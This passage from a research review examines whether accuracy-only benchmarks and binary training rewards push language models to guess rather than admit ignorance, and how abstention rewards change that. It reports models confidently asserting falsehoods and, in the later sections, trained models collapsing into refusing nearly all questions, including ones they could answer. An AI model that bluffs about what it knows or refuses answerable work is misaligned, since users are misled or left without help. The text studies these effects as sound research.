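The check lowered ordinary accuracy (the first column) for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Yet it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5's share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell by 7 points. Gemini 3 Pro's share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, while its accuracy fell by 10 points. These shares are the first column minus the second, because the score at L = 1 is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers.

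With open rubrics, the check raised the score of every model at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so at zero Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers. The small gains at zero therefore show that a second attempt slightly improves accuracy.

The check also raises all four scores in the closed column for L = 1. Most of the benefit therefore comes from penalising errors, whether or not the question mentions the penalty. Based on the rounded figures, a hidden penalty of a little over half a point would have made the check worthwhile for all four models. Stating the penalty solves the separate problem of keeping a cautious model from losing points when a test rewards guessing.

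Claude Opus 4.5 shows how large that loss can be. On questions with no added instructions, it abstained about a third of the time, and its accuracy was 12 points below GPT-5's. The gap shrank to 4 points when the questions asked for a best guess, so about two thirds of it came from how often the models answered rather than what they knew.

The experiment covers one test and one crude method, with default settings and without equalising costs. It is also unclear which version of one model was tested, because the guide to the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5. This hardly matters, since the argument rests on comparing each model with itself.

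### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Open rubrics will reduce falsehoods directly only if models act on them. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the models did so to some extent. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Stating a penalty of 1, without any consistency check, raised Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models still abstained far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although it had in effect been told to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. The models were either overconfident or not applying the threshold.

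In other experiments, models responded even less to the stated scoring. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and stated the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In the harshest setting, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. In the mildest, a correct answer earned 8 and a wrong one lost 1, so even a blind guess had a positive expected score. According to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), leading models refused more as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximised their score. They chose better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value.

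*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested a range of models on Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions, and school mathematics problems. The models answered almost every question, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was so high that they should have abstained on most. Their choices were close to optimal up to a penalty of 5 and much worse from 10 upwards. A model that ignored the penalty could produce this pattern, since answering is often the right choice when the penalty is low. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) similarly calls leading models "effectively penalty-blind" when only the prompt mentions the penalty.

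These results conflict with the *Nature* paper, in which abstention rose with the threshold. The questions may explain the difference, because a model may recognise an unfamiliar name more easily than a flaw in its own reasoning about physics. Wording may also matter. Kalai and colleagues told the models what they would earn by abstaining. *I-CALM* (2026), which tries to encourage abstention through the prompt alone, found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. But performance seemed similar when Kalai and colleagues tried a small version of their experiment with penalties, so wording is at best part of the explanation.

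Models that ignore a penalty for wrong answers may still have a useful estimate of how likely they are to be right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* also found that scores improved when the researchers asked for the model's confidence and applied the threshold themselves, withholding answers that fell below it. The models did not use these estimates when deciding whether to answer.

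Open rubrics are still valid as tests, since a test is supposed to expose what models do badly. But adding a sentence about penalties to prompts will not reliably make today's models cautious. Developers would have to train them to respond to the stated penalty.

### Do scores shape the models that companies release?

To show that developers care about the ten tests, Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI both publish results on many of them. This shows that the companies advertise with these scores, but not that the scores ever led either company to choose a model that guesses over one that abstains. In its summary of the argument, OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes the pressure from benchmarks as selection among models after release, which is a much less direct influence than a reward during training.

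Naboulsi raises the related problem that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes, and analyse the training objective and the scoring rule, but do not separate the two causes by experiment. The GPT-5-mini comparison comes closest to separating them because it holds the model's knowledge fixed, but it varies the instruction given at the time of the test, not the incentives under which OpenAI developed the model.

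Tests would influence models more directly if developers copied the tests' grading into training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers does use the same scoring, and experiments have shown that this can make models abstain less often. Developers may have adopted that scoring because it resembles the tests, or because it is the easiest reward to compute. If ease was the reason, changing the leaderboards would not by itself change the training.

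The most obvious difficulty for the argument is that companies competing on the same leaderboards release models with very different guess rates, from 4% to about 69% on AA-Omniscience. Leaderboards therefore do not force a company to release a model that guesses. OpenAI, for example, replaced o4-mini with a model that was less accurate on SimpleQA but far more cautious.

A weaker version of the argument still holds despite this. Binary grading lowers a model's score when it is cautious, and each company decides whether to accept the lower score. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA was about 6 points lower when it was given only the questions than when it was told to guess. That loss may be serious when rival models are only a few points apart, and trivial otherwise.

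Commercial pressure could lead models to guess even without leaderboards. In a September 2025 article for The Conversation, "Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow", Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued that users want confident answers and would soon abandon ChatGPT if it replied "I don't know" to 30% of queries. Xing also argued that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is hard to justify for a consumer product that handles millions of queries a day but worthwhile in fields such as medicine and finance, where errors have serious consequences.

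Users plausibly prefer confident answers, which fits the experiments in which hurried human judges approved persuasive falsehoods. But Xing's figure of 30% looks too high for ordinary use. On typical ChatGPT prompts with web search, OpenAI found a major factual error in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses. A model that abstained in those cases would disappoint users far less often than that figure implies, even if it also withheld some correct answers. A chatbot can also say which part of an answer it is unsure of instead of refusing.

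The objection about computation applies to some methods more than others. The consistency check needs three calls to the model instead of one. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the most expensive model, Grok 4, cost about $950 for roughly 43,000 planned answers, or about two cents each with the checks included. Tripling the cost of every query would matter a great deal to a free service but hardly at all to a lawyer checking a citation. GPT-5-mini needed no second answer to abstain, because it had learned to do so by itself.

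*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that hallucination originates in the architecture of language models, which represent statistical patterns in text and have no mechanism for detecting that a statement lacks support. On this view, a model could learn to write "I don't know" in certain contexts, but only as another pattern of words, and it could not determine when abstaining was appropriate. Better benchmarks might therefore reduce some hallucinations but could not remove the cause.

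The evidence is against the strong form of this claim. Experiments on models' internal activity have found signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones and affect whether the model abstains. The answers GPT-5-mini gave were also right more than four times as often as those it withheld. Whether this skill counts as knowledge or as a learned pattern makes little difference to a user. A weaker form of the claim is better supported, because some errors, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, show almost no sign of doubt, and no scoring rule can teach a model to act on a signal it lacks.

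Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a penalty or a confidence threshold, so closed rubrics are closer to everyday use than open ones. A person who asks about a drug dose expects the chatbot to account for the danger of a wrong answer without being told. A model might follow stated thresholds and still misjudge the stakes when nobody mentions them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each context could measure how well a model judges unstated stakes, although they admit that assessing different harms is difficult.

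### What tests and developers report now

Penalties for errors have become more common since 2025, but mostly in tests of factual reliability. AA-Omniscience's headline figure is a net score, which Kalai and colleagues trace to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports both accuracy and error rates on SimpleQA.

Elsewhere, accuracy is still usually the headline figure. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3, which used SimpleQA accuracy this way even though the people who wrote the test did not intend it. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model answered 74.2% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly with tools. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) names four more tests that give no credit for abstaining, including MMLU and GSM8K. But those four are old, and leading models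 now do so well on them that they probably do little to encourage guessing.

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how the organization runs Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with a prompt that openly encourages guessing. The prompt tells models that this is "a guessing game, not a test" and that there is no penalty for being wrong. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' own wording for questions with no penalty, though it may look like the incentive they criticize. Because the prompt asks every model to guess, a cautious model need not lose points for its caution, which makes the score a fairer measure of knowledge. The score does not measure how often a model guesses when nobody asks it to.

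Kalai and colleagues' proposal to add stated penalties to the main tests of reasoning and coding has therefore made little visible progress. Yet some models have become much more cautious without it. In the ten months after AA-Omniscience appeared, the guess rate of Google's leading models fell from 88% to 15%. If Google was responding to the new test, a single prominent score that penalises errors can change a company's priorities. That would support the view that incentives matter but contradict the prediction that extra hallucination tests would not be enough. The timing alone doesn't establish that Google was responding to the test, and OpenAI faced the same test but let the guess rate rise in GPT-6.2 Astra.

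## What happens when training rewards admitting ignorance

The most direct way to test whether rewards cause guessing is to train copies of one model on the same questions and vary only the reward for each kind of answer. Several groups have done this, mostly with open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models guess much less when abstaining is rewarded more than a wrong answer. But the same reward can make a model decline questions it could have answered, sometimes nearly all of them.

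### A middle reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different group from SimpleQA, trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For one copy of each model, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which is binary grading on a different scale. For another copy, it was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows averages over CRAG and three other question sets, all answered without documents to consult. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

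| | Accuracy | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| Llama, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Llama, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 79% |
| Qwen, two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 99% |
| Qwen, three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 16% |

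The two trained copies of Llama had the same pretraining and the same training questions, so differences in pretraining knowledge cannot explain why they behaved differently. They differed only in the reward for abstaining. The copy that received −1 for abstaining guessed on every question it did not know the answer to, while the copy that received 0 guessed on less than a third of the questions it did not know.

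The cautious copy of Llama, trained with the three-valued reward, also got fewer questions right, but most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. Per 100 questions, the copy trained with the two-valued reward gave 48.5 more answers but got only 5.7 more right, or about 12% of the additional answers.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-valued reward gives every attempt −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-valued reward, the abstentions score above the average, and training makes them more frequent. If the rest of the attempts are correct, the abstentions score below the average and become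 rarer.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, keeping 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With an abstention reward of r, answering has the higher expected reward if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. These experiments used Llama 3.1 8B on the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents supplied.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Accuracy | Wrong | Guess rate |
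|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 99% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 32% |

The guess rate falls at every step, as the incentive explanation predicts, but later steps sacrifice more accuracy for each wrong answer they remove. Moving from −1 to −0.5 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and wrong answers by 12.6 points. Moving from 0 to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6 points. The second change makes sense only for someone who considers a wrong answer considerably worse than a missing one.

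### Scoring an abstention as a success

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer. During training, a second language model checked each response against web pages about the topic. The response earned 1 if the second model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any.

With that reward alone, a model could earn the maximum by abstaining every time. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, β × KL, where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output has drifted from the original model's. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Correct answers and abstentions get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, while wrong answers become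 very rare.

Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 38% of the time and abstains 2% of the time. The best policy would answer correctly 97% of the time and abstain 3% of the time. If the original model were instead correct 2% of the time, wrong 90% and abstained 8%, the best policy would abstain 80% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and the learned behavior has to generalize to new questions, but the calculation shows why the model should abstain mostly on questions it usually gets wrong.

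Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on requests from real chatbot users, then tested it on PopQA (short questions, many about obscure subjects) and GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions). The prompts allowed "I don't know".

| | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, after | Correct among attempted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 71.2% → 26.8% | 55.2% | 22.3% → 40.2% |
| GPQA | 50.0% → 28.3% | 27.5% | 49.4% → 60.9% |

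Chen and colleagues also made both versions of the model answer every question. On PopQA, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after; on GPQA, it was 48.2% before and 48.8% after. The model's knowledge had changed little, so errors fell almost entirely because it was less willing to answer.

Forced answers also give a rough estimate of how many correct answers the trained model loses by abstaining. On PopQA, it got 20.6% of questions right when it had to answer and 18.0% when it could abstain, so only about one in twenty of its abstentions replaced a correct answer. On GPQA, about one in six did, which is less than the one in four that blind guessing would get right with four options.

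### Scoring a stated probability

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. The system that displays the answer can then withhold it if the stated probability is too low. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way with the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to judge forecasts.

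Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, it earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when right and −0.6² = −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of only 0.20. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being correct, p, so training rewards the model for stating its confidence honestly. The first term grows with p, so training also rewards giving the answer most likely to be right.

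A scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities in this way is called proper. Penalizing the absolute difference between q and c instead of its square would not be proper, because the best report for an answer with a 60% chance would be 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some recently proposed confidence rewards are not proper, so they may not produce calibrated models.

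Even a proper scoring rule can reward deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the logarithmic score, which is also proper, replaces the Brier score. If a model gives an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and honestly states 50% confidence, it earns an average of 0.5 for correctness but loses 0.69 for uncertainty, a net loss of 0.19. It would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version does not reward this strategy.

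Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs, some with the relevant paragraphs removed. Training with ordinary binary rewards gave 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The new reward gave 62.1% accuracy and a gap of 3 points.

On six unfamiliar test sets, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 40 points for the base model, 46 after ordinary training and 21 with the new reward. After ordinary training, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), while the new reward raised the AUROC to 0.68. The improvement carried over to new topics, but the model's stated confidence was still too far off to be a good guide to its reliability.

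*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same reward from the break-even rule. It assumes that users' confidence thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that each user sees an answer only if the stated probability reaches their threshold. Averaging a suitably scaled reward over all those users gives c − (q − c)². Training on the Brier score therefore prepares a model for every error penalty at once.

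Wu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA. Its calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. They conclude that a model can learn to estimate its uncertainty separately from learning facts. But SimpleQA is a weak test of this, because a model that gets nearly every question wrong can get a low calibration error by always stating a low probability of being right.

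### Training a model to follow a stated penalty

Leading models adjust poorly when a question states the penalty for errors. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to adjust by putting a different confidence threshold in each training prompt and setting the penalty for errors to match, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to a step in GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, where abstentions earn 0 and wrong answers carry a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answers score −1 and the abstentions +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the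 standard deviation is 4.5, so the scores are the same. The size of the penalty affects the scores only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and those were rare.

They fix this by leaving out the division. Very large penalties then destabilise training, so they gradually scale down all the rewards for high thresholds, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way learned to respond to the threshold. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%.

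The model still fell 9 points short of the 90% target, but the experiment shows that even small language models can be trained to account for a stated penalty. This makes Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics more practical, since developers could train models to respond to them.

### When a model stops answering

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* how easily a reward for abstaining can make a model abstain too often. They trained IBM's Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion) on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Each table cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

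| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At a reward of 0.3, Qwen made about a quarter as many errors as at −0.5, while Granite stopped answering altogether. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better internal calibration, but the models' accuracy before training may be a simpler explanation. Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would score best by answering everything if its average accuracy were above the break-even point, and nothing if it were below. Granite's 47% is just below the 50% threshold, where its abstentions jumped from 7% to 78%, and Qwen's 68%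 is above every threshold in the table. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump is far too large to be chance.

Training can make this worse. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, a weak model's attempts at many questions are all either wrong or abstentions, and each such set of attempts pushes the model towards abstaining. In one of the paper's runs with the three-valued reward, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question. All its attempts then earned the same reward, so it had nothing left to learn from.

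Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model that has almost stopped answering has trouble recovering. If a model answers with probability a, the effect of the reward on that probability is proportional to a × (1 − a). The KL penalty, which developers rely on to prevent extreme changes, pulls the model back towards the original with a strength proportional to the same factor. The factor is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.001 when a is 0.1%, so at that point both the reward and the penalty have almost no effect on how often the model answers.

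In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard trivia, scored so that answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so losing points on hard questions had taught it to stop answering in general.

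A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps before it recovered. Che and colleagues chose the mixture to trigger the collapse, so the experiment shows that collapse can happen but doesn't show that it is common. Wei and colleagues avoided collapse with an error penalty of 1, perhaps because their models could answer enough of the questions.

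An unreliable grader can have a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions. A checker that rejects correct answers over their wording lowers the expected reward for answering, which pushes the model to abstain.

Researchers have found several ways to prevent models from abstaining too often. Gao and colleagues adapt the reward to each question. An abstention earns 1 if none of the model's attempts at the question is correct, and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one is. They also begin by giving half the questions an ordinary binary reward, so that the model explores what it can answer before it learns to abstain. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly with this method,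 compared with 34.9% and 11.5% with the fixed three-valued reward and 38.7% and 55.3% before training.

Per 1,000 questions, the version trained with the adaptive reward gives 78 more correct answers and 52 more wrong ones than the other trained version. It is therefore better only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Che and colleagues prefer to keep abstention out of training. Their model must always answer during training and is rewarded for correct answers and accurate confidence estimates. After training, a fixed rule withholds its low-confidence answers. Trained this way on the same mixture, the small model answered more questions and became more accurate. The confidence estimate came from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether the method works as well with confidence the model states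 in words.

### The effect of size

Wei and colleagues applied the three-valued reward to models of several sizes. The figures below, calculated from their results, are for CRAG with retrieved documents.

| | Accuracy, before → after | Guess rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45% → 38% | 83% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% → 50% | 75% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56% → 58% | 62% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% → 49% | 85% → 42% |
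| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% → 57% | 85% → 45% |

The largest model had the lowest guess rate before training and one of the highest afterwards, although its rate also fell. After training, all five models answered between 16% and 22% of the questions wrongly, despite a tenfold range in size. In these experiments, the reward had more effect than size on how often a model guessed.

The smallest Qwen model lost 7 points of accuracy as it became more cautious, while the others lost none. This fits the other evidence that weaker models are easier to push into abstaining too much. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model Wei and colleagues trained, also improved. Its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% across the four question sets, and its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

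The method from He and colleagues worked on models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Both are small by the standards of late 2026. A frontier model would presumably start with better self-knowledge, which should make selective abstention easier to teach, but these experiments do not test that.

### New topics, long answers and search

Training a model to abstain on one kind of question can make it more cautious on others, including those where it needs less caution. Gao and colleagues trained only on Natural Questions, then tested their models on biomedical questions. Under the adaptive reward, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%. The fixed three-valued reward reduced wrong answers further, to 4.0%, but accuracy fell to 39.0%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the fixed reward lowered Llama's accuracy by 11 points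 and the adaptive reward lowered it by 2.

Whether the results on multiple-choice questions carry over to open ones is less certain. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open mathematics problems, it never learned to abstain, because its answers were almost never "I don't know" initially and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. When they first fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", the trained model abstained on 39% of the problems. But it got only 35% right, compared with 66% for the model trained without those examples.

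In long answers, a model can leave out a doubtful detail instead of refusing the whole request. Chen and colleagues' training cut the average number of claims Qwen3 8B made in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the dropped claims were false. On two tests of long answers, the average share of wrong claims fell from 62% to 38%.

The design of the reward also mattered. Chen and colleagues tried rewarding the model for the share of its claims that the evidence supported. The model learned to write safe generalities and irrelevant truths, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The all-or-nothing reward left that score almost unchanged at 53.9. But even this reward produced short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak.

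Agents that search for information are harder to train, because whether they can answer depends on what they find. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that required several steps. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention a fixed amount. When that amount was 0.05, the model abstained on 99.9% of the questions. By the break-even rule, it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right, and a copy trained with no reward for abstaining got 49% right. The abstaining model seems to have learned to collect the easy reward before it learned to search.

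Fine-tuning the model first on 5,000 examples of successful searching prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues then set a separate abstention reward for each question. The reward was lower for questions the model had often answered correctly, and they adjusted it whenever the model abstained too much or too little. Wrong answers fell to 28%, from 44% for a model that earned nothing for abstaining, while accuracy fell only from 55% to 53%. A fixed reward of 0.2 removed about as many errors but reduced accuracy to 49%.

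Adding unanswerable questions to the training data, which worked for Song and colleagues in mathematics, had unpredictable effects on these agents. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, a model trained from scratch refused 52% of the test questions, while one that had first learned to search refused fewer than 2%.

### Errors that survive

None of these rewards came close to eliminating false answers. After Chen and colleagues' training, Qwen3 8B abstained on more than half of PopQA's questions, yet about 60% of the answers it gave were wrong. Damani and colleagues' model sometimes gave conflicting answers to the same question with high confidence in each, so the stated probabilities added up to more than 100%.

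Some of these errors probably come from imperfect training, and better rewards could remove them. Others may be misconceptions that show little internal sign of doubt. A penalty can correct a misconception that appears in the training questions, but the model has no obvious way to recognise a similar one elsewhere. At best it can learn that it is often wrong about a subject and lower its confidence in all its answers on that subject, which would also suppress correct ones.

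Reinforcement learning meant to make a model honest can entrench its wrong guesses if the grader accepts them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models remember their own false answers when training reinforces them. In multiple-choice questions about those falsehoods, the models became less likely to choose "none of the above", and they did not forget the falsehoods as training continued. A KL penalty did not solve the problem.

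### Rewards in released models

OpenAI has said that it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting when it could not complete a task. Employees of Meta, ByteDance and Alibaba helped develop the methods described here, but their papers concern experimental versions of open-weight models and are not evidence of how those companies train their own chatbots.

The guess rates of Google's models on AA-Omniscience fell steeply from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon while their accuracy changed little, which is roughly what these experiments would predict. A higher reward for abstaining could produce that pattern, but so could fine-tuning on well-chosen examples of "I don't know" or a separate check that withholds doubtful answers. The test scores cannot show which of these, if any, Google used.
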